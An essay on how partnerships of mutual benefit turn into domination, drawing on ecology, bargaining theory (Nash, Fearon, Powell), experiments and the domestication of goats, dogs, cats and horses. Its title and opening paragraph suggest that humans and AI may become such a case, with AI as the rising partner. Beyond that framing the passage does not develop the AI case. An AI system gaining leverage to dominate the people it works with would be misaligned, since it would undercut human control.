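# How partnerships of mutual benefit have turned into domination, among animals, among peoples and perhaps with AI

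## What counts as mutualism and what counts as domination

In biology, mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Bees and flowering plants have such a relationship, and by most accounts so do people and their livestock. Peoples and states enter comparable arrangements when they trade or form alliances. Some of these partnerships have lasted. In others, the side whose capability grew faster (the rising partner) ended up ruling the other side (the declining partner), using it up, or doing without it. "Declining" is relative, so a side can grow richer every year and still decline if its partner grows faster. Humans and artificial intelligence (AI) may become a new instance of this pattern, with humans as the declining partner.

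For several thousand years people fed and sheltered horses, and bred them to pull and carry. In the twentieth century engines took over the work, and across the industrial countries owners sold horses for slaughter or stopped breeding replacements, so numbers collapsed within a few decades. Owners did this because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed, not out of hostility. Many of the horses that remained were riding animals or pets, and lived easier lives than cart-horses had. Whether this was a good partnership that ended or domination throughout depends on what we mean by "partnership" and "domination".

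### Mutualism

*Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions* (1994), by the ecologist Judith Bronstein, uses "mutualism" for any interaction between species that usually gives both partners a net benefit. This definition depends only on outcomes. The partners need not gain equally or care about each other. Bronstein calls the underlying idea "mutual exploitation for mutual gain". Typically one partner performs a service and the other provides a reward. Rewards can take a lot of resources to produce (a milkweed can put up to 37 per cent of the carbon it fixes while flowering into nectar), so we should expect organisms to provide as little as will still secure the service. Most pollinators leave a plant species once they find better nectar elsewhere.

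"Better off" usually means that individuals with the partner do better than individuals without it, as Bronstein writes in *Mutualism* (2020). The standard experiment is to take the partner away. Bronstein's 1994 review describes one by the ecologists Cushman and Whitham, who worked in Arizona with treehoppers, small sap-sucking insects. Ants drink the treehoppers' sugary waste and drive off their predators. In 1985 and 1987, keeping the ants away cut the average number of treehoppers on a plant by 54 to 68 per cent. In 1986 the ants were about as common as before, but keeping them away made no detectable difference because a jumping spider that eats treehoppers was rare that year.

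Benefit can also be measured in more than one way. Boucher, James and Keeler (1982) pointed out that two definitions had coexisted for decades, one based on the reproductive success of individuals and the other on the population as a whole. Neither definition measures how good a life the organism has.

### Domination

Domination is a relationship in which one side can set the terms of the other's life at will, and the other can neither refuse nor leave. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to Rome and has little to do with modern parties of that name. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), described the dominated person as exposed to others who can interfere "more or less at will and with impunity". A person can be dominated even if no one interferes, as a slave is when a kind master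 leaves him alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* applies the same thought to a colony. Suppose an empire has unlimited authority over a colony but mostly leaves it alone. The colony then wins independence, and its new government taxes and regulates more than the empire did. If freedom is the absence of interference, the colonists have become less free. Republicans think they have become freer. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that if England could compel the American colonists to pay one penny, it could by the same power compel them to pay their last penny.

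Some philosophers object that this is an obscure way of talking about risk. They say a master is bad because he might interfere, so little is wrong if the chance of that is tiny. Republican philosophers reply that it matters why the chance is tiny. A master's mild temper and a law that strips him of his authority can both keep a slave safe, but only the law reduces his power over the slave. The difference matters in a long partnership because a master's temper can change, an heir can take his place, and prices can shift, as they did for horses, which were safe for as long as using them for hauling was profitable.

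A second objection is that parents hold a great deal of unchecked power over their small children, and most of us think the relationship is valuable anyway. So calling a relationship domination does not settle whether it is bad on balance, and this holds for relationships with animals too. The republican writers did not design the concept for animals, but its structural part applies to them well enough, because someone else decides when a cow breeds and when she dies whether or not she understands who decides.

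### Numbers, welfare and control

Livestock can benefit from a relationship that humans control. *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* (Smits, Joosten and colleagues, 2023) defines domestication as a relationship over many generations in which humans take control of another organism's reproduction and care to secure a steady supply of what it provides. The paper also calls domestication a form of mutualism, which is consistent with human control because mutualism concerns who benefits, not who decides.

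To describe how a declining partner is faring, we therefore need three measures: its numbers, its welfare (how well its members live) and control (who decides how they live). These can move in different directions. The domestic chicken is the most numerous bird on Earth, yet farmers decide which chickens breed and slaughter most of those raised for meat at a few weeks old. After engines replaced working horses, there were far fewer horses, but many of them lived more comfortably, and humans controlled them as much as before.

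The word "domesticated" covers very different degrees of human control. According to Smits and colleagues, people have bred dromedaries for tameness for at least four thousand years, and some populations for speed or milk. House cats have lived near people for about ten thousand years, but until very recently people had hardly any say in which cats mated. Smits and colleagues also take the growing number of captive dromedaries as a sign of how highly people value the traits they have bred into them. That seems right, and if herd size reflects what owners value, it is not good evidence of the animals' welfare.

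### Two baselines

"Without each other" can mean two things. A side's no-interaction baseline is how well off it would be if the two sides had never met. Its disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails now. In social contract theory, what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "no agreement position" plays the same role as the disagreement point. The baseline and the disagreement point are often the same at first contact, but they can differ later.

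An imaginary valley grows its own food, weaves its own cloth and lives on 10 units of income a year. A distant town lives on 18. If the valley grows a dye plant for the town's workshops, they can make 30 together, 2 more than they make apart. They agree to trade and split the gain evenly, so the valley gets 11 and the town 19. A generation later, the valley's looms have rotted and nobody remembers how to use them. If trade stopped now, the valley would get only 4, while the town would still get 18. They would make 22 apart, so the gain from trading is now 8. Splitting that gain evenly gives the valley a total of 8 and the town 22.

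| | Valley | Town | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| If they had never met | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| First bargain | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| If trade stops a generation later | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Bargain a generation later | 8 | 22 | 30 |

The valley agrees to the later bargain freely, without any threat from the town, and is right to, because 8 is better than 4. But it is still worse off than if the town had never existed. An even split is the simplest rule, and the formal theory of bargaining has others, but the valley ends up worse off under any rule that gives it less than three quarters of the gain, the share it needs to get back to 10.

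Gauthier (1986) argued in *Morals by agreement* that bargaining is fair only if its starting point excludes any advantage that one side gained by making the other worse off. He rejected as starting points both what the parties could threaten and the state they would reach without cooperating. His claim is about justice, but actual bargainers start from what will happen to them if they walk out.

The same gap between baselines appears in a biological model of organisms that do not bargain. In *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution*, Law and Dieckmann (1998) modelled two species, with resources flowing only from a victim to an exploiter. The victim's population is 4,500 when it lives alone and falls to 1,154 when the exploiter arrives. The victim then evolves defences that reduce the drain, and its population recovers to 2,531. But these defences raise its death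 rate when it lives alone, so much that only 212 would remain if the exploiter now disappeared. Natural selection comes to favour victims that stay attached to the exploiter and reproduce together with it. An observer who arrived after first contact would see a population that had more than doubled in partnership and would nearly vanish without it, so the relationship would count as a mutualism in any removal experiment.

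de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005), in *Understanding Mutualism When There is Adaptation to the Partner*, supplied the bookkeeping. The benefit that a removal experiment measures is the sum of two things: the real gain over never having had the partner, and "evolved dependence", meaning the ability to live alone that the species has lost by adapting to the partner. For Law and Dieckmann's victim the sum is

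(2,531 − 4,500) + (4,500 − 212) = 2,531 − 212,

or −1,969 + 4,288 = 2,319. The apparent benefit of 2,319 is made entirely of dependence, with a real loss underneath.

Something close to this happened in the laboratory when the biologist Kwang Jeon kept amoebae infected with bacteria. The infection greatly harmed the amoebae at first. In Law and Dieckmann's summary of the results, 93 per cent of amoeba clones were viable before the infection, 82 per cent after years of living with the bacteria, and 7 per cent when Jeon then removed the bacteria. The amoebae had come to need the bacteria but, as far as anyone could tell, did not gain from them.

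In the model, a victim would escape the trap if it could turn its defences on when attached to the exploiter and off when alone, because it would then carry no burden from them when alone. The valley could likewise escape by keeping a few looms working. The no-interaction baseline is also hard to observe. de Mazancourt and colleagues conclude that removing the partner is the only test most field biologists can run, even though it cannot separate gain from dependence. Historians are in a worse position because they cannot rerun a kingdom's history without its trading partner.

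### Leverage

What a side can get in a bargain also depends on its leverage, which is its ability to withhold something the other side needs or to inflict a loss the other side cares about. The valley still has some leverage, because the town falls from 22 to 18 if the valley stops growing dye.

Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, worked out what leverage does over evolutionary time. Their model has a host, such as a clover plant, and a partner, such as the bacteria that live in its roots and supply it with nitrogen. The partner has a net effect β on the host, which can be positive or negative. The host has some ability α to tell good partners from bad and to deal less with the bad ones. How often they interact is

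f = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

If α is zero, f is one half, so a partner gets half of the possible interaction whatever it does. If α is 2, a partner with β = 2 gets 98 per cent and a partner with β = −2 gets 2 per cent. Because helping lowers a partner's own fitness, a partner whose host can't favour helpful partners always evolves to give less and ends up an exploiter. If the host is able enough to favour them, a partner benefits from being useful.

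Maintaining the ability to discriminate burdens the host. When a partner is close to harmless, the host gains little by discriminating and evolves to do it less, and exploitation returns. If the burden of discriminating (or of helping) rises past a threshold, a stable mutualism collapses into exploitation, and lowering the burden again does not restore it. These results come from a model, which does not establish how often real partnerships are near such a threshold.

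### How a mutualism ends, or doesn't

A mutualism between unequal partners can develop in three ways. One partner can gain control of the other. One can abandon the other because it has found a better partner or no longer needs what the other supplied. Or the mutualism can persist.

The town can abandon the valley even if nothing in the valley changes. Suppose a chemist in the town invents a synthetic dye, and the town can now make 26 on its own. The valley's 4 and the town's 26 already come to 30, so trade no longer produces a gain to share, and the town has no reason to keep buying. The valley drops to 4. Horses were abandoned in roughly this way when engines replaced them.

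Biologists use slightly different categories. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists three ways a mutualism breaks down: a shift to antagonism, a switch to new partners, and abandonment. The last two both leave a partner behind, and they are fairly common. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate occasions on which seed plants gave up their root fungi. Antagonism is a broader category than control. Jäger and colleagues give the example of some yucca moths that descend from pollinators but no longer pollinate. They still lay their eggs in the flowers, where the larvae eat the seeds. These moths exploit the yucca, but they don't control its life as a farmer controls a cow's.

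A partnership can last even as one partner gets less from it. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, took soil from Michigan plots that had been fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years and from unfertilised plots beside them, then grew clover seedlings with a little soil from one or the other. The bacterium that clover does best with was about a third as common in the fertilised field soil. A set of genes that makes bacteria poor partners was more than 28 times as common in the root nodules of plants grown with that soil. Each change accounted for roughly half of the benefit the clover had lost. The partnership continued, without either partner taking control. Decline can also reverse, at least in simulations. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability*,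 many of the simulated paths that ended in stable mutualism had first passed through a period of parasitism.

Often there may have been no mutualism to begin with. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) cites a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacteria, of which 32 seem to have started as parasites and only 9 as mutualists. Even in the textbook partnership between reef-building corals and the algae inside them, it is well established that the coral benefits, but not that the algae do. The algae hand over about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen, so a population that would double in 3 days outside takes 70 to 100 days inside. Shelter from strong light or viruses may partly make up for these losses in algae that live inside other organisms.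 The same doubt applies to herds, trading posts and protectorates, where the stronger side has usually left most of the records, so each case needs its own evidence that both sides gained at the start.

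## Bargaining with a partner whose power is growing

Once the imaginary valley had stopped weaving, it had less to fall back on and got a worse bargain. Bargaining theory lets us work out how much worse. It also explains why a declining partner that foresees this may be unable to secure better terms in advance, even if the other partner would gladly promise them.

### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational people should expect to get when they could gain by cooperating in several ways. He assumed they bargain equally well and know each other's preferences, then set conditions for a sensible answer. The two should not settle on a deal if another would make both better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the deal.

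Only one rule meets these conditions. Let u₁ and u₂ be what the two sides get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement points. They choose the deal that makes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. Nash measured gains from the disagreement point, so his version has zeros for d₁ and d₂. The fuller form is the one in the lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026).

The valley and the town have 30 to share, so if the valley gets v, the town gets 30 − v. With the original disagreement points, 10 for the valley and 18 for the town, the product of their gains is (v − 10)(12 − v), which is largest at v = 11. If the valley's disagreement point falls to 4, the product becomes (v − 4)(12 − v), which is largest at v = 8. Nash's rule therefore gives the same even splits as before. As long as the two sides can freely pass income to each other, each one-unit fall in the valley's disagreement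 point moves half a unit of income from the valley to the town.

This assumes that an extra unit of income matters as much to a poor valley as to a rich one. If the valley instead values income by its square root, so that each unit matters more the closer it is to hunger, the same rule gives it 7.7. The valley's share is smaller because a side gets a worse deal when it can't withstand a breakdown.

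In the 1950 paper, neither side can affect the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. Suppose the town can close the only road out of the valley if talks fail, which would leave the valley worse off by 3 and the town by 1. The disagreement points become 1 for the valley and 17 for the town, and the valley's share falls from 8 to 7, even if the road never closes. A threat improves the town's bargain whenever carrying it out would hurt the valley more than the town, provided the valley believes it.

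### Power as the other side's dependence

The town's power over the valley had grown before anyone threatened to close a road, because of a change in the valley and not in the town's own disagreement point, which had stayed at 18. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a general theory on this observation, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and shrinks as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. Emerson objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and take orders from another.

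In the valley's later bargain, each side gains 4 from trading. That is half the valley's income but less than a fifth of the town's, so the valley probably wants the trade to continue more than the town does. Emerson pointed out that when both sides depend heavily on each other, their power doesn't cancel out, since each can still make the other do a great deal.

### The commitment problem

A long-term agreement may not protect a partner that foresees its own decline. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such an agreement can fail even when both sides want it and neither misunderstands the other, because the side that will be stronger later can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

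Suppose two sides share a benefit worth 1 a year. Each values a year's benefit at 0.9 times the previous year's (0.9 is their discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 10. Either side can fight instead. The winner takes the whole stream, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 if it fought now, but only 0.3 if it fought next year or later.

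Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the declining side and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to the rising side. That adds up to 8, so peace would save 2. If they agreed to split the benefit 70 to 30 forever, they would get 7 and 3, which is better for both than fighting.

The trouble comes next year, when the rising side could get 6 by fighting and has no reason to settle for 3. The declining side could then get only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 by fighting, so it would accept any terms worth at least 2, and the rising side would offer no more. Today, the most the rising side can do is hand over the whole of this year's benefit. Peace is therefore worth at most

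1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

to the declining side. It fights, and the saving of 2 is lost.

In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. The rising side need not be greedy or dishonest, because its new position gives it an incentive to reopen the terms. The declining side cannot bind itself either. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than giving way, the rising side would gain nothing by pressing it, but when next year comes, the declining side would rather take the 2.

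Peace holds only if the declining side's chance of winning falls by no more than about 0.044 by next year. If q is its chance next year, it accepts peace when 1 + 0.9(10q − 1) is at least 6, so q must be at least 0.656.

That limit is so tight partly because the rising side takes everything that peace saves next year. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition under which bargaining fails however the two sides divide the saving. It compares the growth in what the rising side can get by fighting, here 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, with what peace saves now, which is 2. Because 3.4 is larger, no division that the rising side would respect next year can prevent the fight. The tolerable shift still depends a great deal on the division:

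| Who gets next year's saving from peace | Value of peace now, if the chance falls to 0.3 | Largest fall from 0.7 that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| The rising side | 2.8 | 0.044 |
| Both equally, as in Nash's solution | 3.7 | 0.144 |
| The declining side | 4.6 | 0.244 |

Making the fight more damaging can also prevent it, though it doesn't improve the terms. If the declining side lost 6 by fighting instead of 1, fighting now would be worth only 1 to it, which the rising side could match by handing over this year's benefit. From next year on, the rising side could keep everything, because fighting would leave the declining side with less than nothing. So the declining side would keep the peace and get a tenth of the stream.

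"Fighting" here covers more than war. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and officials who insulate a policy from their successors. It requires only that a side can use a wasteful act to secure something now, before its position gets worse. A trading partner, for example, might expel the foreign merchants while it still can.

Fearon's main historical example is July 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too strong. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but he thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

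Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

### When power shifts slowly

A gradual shift in power can avoid the fight and still leave the declining side in the same position. Suppose its chance of winning a fight falls by 0.04 a year, from 0.7 to 0.3 over ten years, and the rising side always offers just enough to prevent one. The declining side then accepts every offer, and its share of the yearly benefit falls from 0.96 in the first year to 0.60 in the tenth. In the eleventh year its share drops to 0.20 and stays there.

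The declining side's shares start high because the rising side is giving it a reason not to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Over the whole period these shares are worth 6 to the declining side, the same as fighting at the start. Anyone who judged the partnership by its yearly returns would think for most of the decade that it was going well. So good terms during a decline are weak evidence that the terms will last.

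Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which each piece of territory a state gains puts it in a stronger position to demand more. If small gains bring only small changes in strength, the other state makes a series of concessions and never fights. But if a concession includes something like a mountain pass, the gaining state's strength can jump and bargaining can break down.

### What happens in the laboratory

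Dustin Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model with students, 36 in each of two versions of the game. A computer paired them anonymously. One student proposed how to divide a dollar, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. A rejection cost both students 20 cents and led to a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in every remaining period. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 afterwards. The students knew all these numbers.

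The game had a 0.3 chance of continuing after each period in one version and a 0.7 chance in the other. With a 0.3 chance, the proposer should in theory offer 73 cents at the start and the other student should accept. With a 0.7 chance, the later periods matter so much that the other student should reject even the whole dollar.

Tingley ran the whole series of pairings twice. In the first run, students rejected 54 per cent of opening offers in the long game and 55 per cent in the short one. In the second, when they had more experience, they rejected 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.08). The difference was clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, which students rejected 61 per cent of the time in the long game and 35 per cent in the short one (p < 0.01). This comparison is better because offers in the short game averaged 63 cents in the second run, and many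 were too low to accept even in theory.

The students moved in the predicted direction but stayed far from the predicted rates of 100 and zero percent. In many other games, a longer future makes people cooperate more because they can punish a cheat later, but here it gives the stronger side more time to use its strength. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, used a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

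Later experiments varied other conditions. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while hiding information from the players made no significant difference when power was shifting. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) used a two-stage game with a new prize to divide at each stage. The declining player could accept the rising player's offer or fight for both prizes. Fights were less common when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, when the players could send each other messages, and when the same pair played repeatedly. Most of these differences were much smaller than theory predicted, but very high fighting costs almost eliminated fights when the rising player's first offer was large enough.

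Experiments with students playing for small sums can show whether people respond to these incentives when they face them. Because Tingley changed only the chance of continuing, that change explains any difference larger than luck would produce. The experiments can't show how often rulers face such incentives or whether they recognise them. The students were told that the odds would change from 0.3 to 0.7, but a king has to guess. He may also have a treasury to fill and rivals at court, and a mistake can do him far more harm than losing a few dollars. Tingley reasonably saw no clear reason why leaders would respond in the opposite direction, but that doesn't show how strongly they would respond.

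### Why declining partners wait

Declining partners often neither fought nor left while they could. One reason is that they were still gaining from the partnership. Suppose the valley could have kept its looms in repair for half a unit a year. It would then have had 10.5 a year indefinitely, instead of 11 for 25 years and 8 after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 105 and the second about 108. Letting the looms rot is therefore the better choice for the people making it, although it leaves their grandchildren with only 8 a year.

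Rulers may care even less about the distant future. In the fighting example, if the loss from fighting stays at a tenth of the stream's value, a ruler with a discount factor below 0.5 prefers peace despite the coming collapse. Tingley quotes the political scientists Ripsman and Levy, who think leaders generally have short time horizons, particularly in democracies.

Leaders can also misjudge the trend. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win. Fearon recounts that the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, based on much better intelligence. Japan could not easily have corrected the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and details of its war plan would have helped them defend against it. A rising partner may therefore have good reasons to hide how strong it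 has become.

A leader who sees the trend may still wait, hoping that it stops or that a better deal turns up. Bismarck came to compare preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". In the worked example, however, when the rising side takes the whole saving from peace, the declining side should wait only if it puts the chance of the shift below about one in nine.

In the 1930s Britain hoped that concessions would satisfy Germany, although the two were rivals more than partners. After Germany annexed Austria, the senior Foreign Office official Alexander Cadogan was ready to believe that this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France kept making larger concessions. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler. In Powell's reading, Britain became less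 willing to make a deal as it learned more about its adversary.

Whoever holds power in the declining society may have different interests from everyone else. In Powell's model of a divided state, the ruling faction goes to war because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better at peace. By the same reasoning, a faction kept in office by the foreign partner's payments has reason to continue the partnership after it has become a bad deal for the country.

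The weaker side also adapts by changing its values so that the stronger side's demands hurt less, which Emerson called "cost reduction." His example is an unpopular girl who badly wants to go on dates, and who loosens her moral views when the young man who occasionally takes her out makes advances. The young man's demand then becomes easier to bear, but she still depends on him as much as before and is just as exposed to his next one. A people that comes to see its old crafts as backward may go through something similar, and we could then infer little about its bargaining position from its contentment.

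### What can hold a bargain in place

Emerson's theory describes four ways to rebalance an unequal relationship. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side provides, or find it elsewhere. It can also get the stronger side to value it more, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, for instance by joining with others in the same position. The valley could grow more of its own food or find a second buyer for its dye. It could also agree with other dye-growing valleys not to undercut one another. That agreement would work until one of them broke it or the town learned to make dye.

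The rising side may want to slow its own rise, since it loses from a fight too. In the worked example, it gets 2 if the declining side fights at once, but 4 if its rise takes ten years. Fearon explains the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which reduced the others' reason to attack. This works for things that a state can hand over and others can count, such as provinces, but is much harder with skills, industry or population growth. A slower rise keeps the peace, but it doesn't protect the terms the declining side eventually gets.

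Trade complicates this bargaining because it can increase the benefits of the partnership while speeding up the shift in power. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment on these two effects, in which the declining side can use sanctions to slow its partner's rise.

In the model, a third party that reliably enforced the agreement, such as a court, would solve the problem, and the 70 to 30 split could last forever. Abbink and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta that compared binding and non-binding side payments and found that only the binding ones reduced conflict. But the enforcer has to stay stronger than the rising side and keep caring about the agreement, and its strength or its commitment can change over a long partnership.

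Hostages can replace a court as a way to enforce promises. Rulers used to send sons to live with an ally, and a company can post a bond that it forfeits if it breaks a contract. In the worked example, the declining side needs terms worth about 5.6 from next year on to prefer peace now. That leaves the rising side with 4.4, when it could get 8 by breaking its word. So the rising side must stand to lose a hostage worth at least 3.6 to it, more than a third of the whole stream. The declining side must also be able to keep the hostage as its own power shrinks. Even then, a pledge that was painful to lose at the start may be trivial to a partner that has become ten times richer.

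Dividing power within the rising side can protect the weaker partner if changing the terms requires the consent of people who gain from keeping them. If a king needs his merchants' agreement to seize a port, they may refuse because they prefer to trade with it. But the merchants may decide they would profit more from owning the port, or the king may stop needing their consent. Laws that protect the weaker partner can also be changed, since, as Powell notes, one Congress can't bind the next. Competition among several rising partners can also protect a weaker one, because it can take its business elsewhere, but only while they remain separate and still want what it sells.

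## Control of the partner's reproduction: domestication

A species loses leverage over people when they start to decide which of its members breed. A wildcat that hunts mice around a granary has some leverage because it can leave and raise its kittens elsewhere if people start to hurt it. Once people control breeding, they favor the animals that stay close, tolerate handling and yield well, and they kill or castrate many of the rest. After enough generations, few of the animals would leave if given the chance, and even fewer could survive on their own. This is the evolved dependence that de Mazancourt and colleagues described, except that one partner now directs the evolution.

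### Three pathways

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder sorted animal domestications into three pathways. *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* (Lecocq and Toomey, 2021) describes how each one begins.

The commensal pathway to domestication begins without a plan, when wild animals come to human settlements for food. (Commensalism is a relationship that benefits one species and has little effect on the other.) The tamest animals come closest and do best, and many generations later people may start to confine and breed them. Dogs and cats are the usual examples.

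On the prey pathway, hunters begin to manage the animals they hunt, perhaps because game has become scarce. They gradually move from managing game to managing herds, and take control of the animals' movements, feeding and breeding. People domesticated cattle, sheep and goats this way. Zeder and Hesse (2000), in *The Initial Domestication of Goats*, studied bones about 10,000 years old from Ganj Dareh, a village in the mountains of western Iran. The villagers had killed most male goats young and kept the females alive for years. Hunters who want meat tend to kill large adult males, but herders need many females and only a few males. The goats were not yet smaller than wild ones, so people had changed which goats they killed before the goats' bodies changed.

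On the directed pathway, people set out from the start to capture and breed a wild species. Lecocq and Toomey put transport animals here, along with most of the domestications of the past century. Their example is the bumblebee, which companies began to rear in the 1980s because growers of greenhouse tomatoes needed pollinators and honeybees pollinate tomatoes poorly. The companies tried several subspecies of the buff-tailed bumblebee and soon settled on the one with the largest colonies and the highest rearing success.

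Only the commensal pathway begins with anything like mutualism, and even there the benefit may at first go only to the animals. The prey pathway begins with people killing the animals, and the directed pathway with people capturing them. So cattle and goats, though among the most familiar animals under human control, are poor examples of a partnership that turned into domination. A managed herd may well have fared better than a hunted one, but people had been doing the hunting.

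People who keep animals don't always come to control their breeding. Lecocq and Toomey point out that African donkey owners do little to manage their animals' mating, and that people have abandoned many modern domestication programmes within a few years. Some species are also very hard to keep in captivity. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested several traits that might explain which hoofed mammals people domesticated, including body size, sociability and breadth of diet. Only vulnerability to capture myopathy, a breakdown of the muscles that can follow when an animal is chased or handled, made a significant difference. Zebras are vulnerable to it, while the ancestors of horses seem to have lost the vulnerability as large predators became rarer around them. This suggests that zebras weren't domesticated partly because capture harmed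 them so much, though people have domesticated too few hoofed species for the test to rule out the other traits.

### Dogs and cats

Dogs are the only animals people domesticated before they began farming. Until recently, the oldest dog securely identified from DNA lived about 10,900 years ago. In *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) identified one from Pınarbaşı in Türkiye that lived about 15,800 years ago and another from Gough's Cave in England that lived about 14,300 years ago. In *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026) reported a dog from the Kesslerloch cave in Switzerland that lived about 14,200 years ago. Researchers still don't know where wolves first became dogs, or which people were involved.

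Some of these early dogs had close ties with people. At Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, people buried a dog with two humans about 14,300 years ago. Its bones show signs of an illness that would have killed it without long human care. At Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave, people treated the bodies of dogs much as they treated their own dead. The dogs at these two sites were genetically closer to each other than to any other known dogs, although the people came from quite different populations. Marsh and colleagues infer that human groups exchanged dogs. If so, people already decided where some dogs lived, but we can't tell whether they also chose which dogs mated. Evidence of good care doesn't show that they did, because people can nurse an animal without controlling its mating.

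It isn't certain that dogs took the commensal pathway either. James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, argued in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* (2021) that hunter-gatherers more probably captured and raised wolf pups. On that account, people controlled individual wolves from the beginning, and scavenging at camps mattered less.

Cats fit the commensal pathway better. De Martino, De Cupere and colleagues analysed 87 ancient and modern cat genomes in *The dispersal of domestic cats from North Africa to Europe* and concluded that domestic cats did not come to Europe with the first farmers. The first European cats that group genetically with domestic ones date from the first century CE. Joris Peters, one of the researchers, suggests in SNSB's *Later than expected* that wildcats settled in North African ports and grain-growing villages because mice, rats and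 fish waste were plentiful there. People would have gained too, since the cats ate the animals that ate their grain. CEPAM, a French archaeology laboratory, reports in its summary of the study that wild and domestic cats interbred widely. Cats could therefore find wild mates whether they stayed in the village or left it. For most of their history together, then, cats and people benefited each other while cats kept control of their own breeding.

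### The horse

Horse DNA can show how that control tightens, because close-kin mating and early breeding both leave marks in it. In *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024) looked for both kinds of mark in 475 ancient horse genomes.

When closely related horses mate, their foal inherits long stretches of identical DNA from both parents. Wild horses avoid such matings, but breeders use them to fix traits they like. Librado and colleagues found such stretches in some of the earliest horses of the modern domestic lineage, which came from the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas.

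To estimate the length of a generation, the researchers compared radiocarbon dates with changes in the DNA. Each generation adds new mutations and reshuffles the parents' chromosomes, so they could roughly count the generations behind a genome. For example, if one horse lived 1,000 years after another and its genome had been through about 135 more generations, each generation lasted 7.4 years on average. The researchers found that average for the past 15,000 years as a whole, but generations in the domestic lineage shortened to about 3.5 years around 2200 BCE, which means that people were breeding from very young horses.

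From about 2700 BCE, the lineage's genetic diversity fell to the level expected of only about 500 breeding animals. Its breeding population then grew almost fourteenfold within 30 generations, and its descendants eventually replaced nearly every other lineage of horses in Eurasia. Generations lengthened again after about 1000 BCE, when there were enough horses to meet demand, and shortened to about 4.1 years in the past two centuries as people developed modern breeds.

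Horse generations had been short once before, in a different lineage. Around 3500 BCE the people of Botai, in what is now Kazakhstan, lived almost entirely on horses. Librado and colleagues analysed 36 Botai horses and found generations about as short as those of 2200 BCE, but no close-kin mating. The horse population around Botai had grown while the climate was good, then declined over the settlement's last 140 to 240 years. The researchers think that hunters began to pen and breed horses as their food ran short, which would be an example of the prey pathway.

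Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, replied that shorter generations may reflect more intensive production without showing that people controlled breeding. Breeders can control mating without shortening generations. Thoroughbreds and Quarter Horses are mated under very close control, yet they have some of the longest generations among modern horses because owners keep breeding from champions for many years. Heavy slaughter of older animals might also shorten generations, by lowering the average age of parents, even if nobody chose the mates. Close-kin mating is therefore better evidence of control, and it appears only in the later horses.

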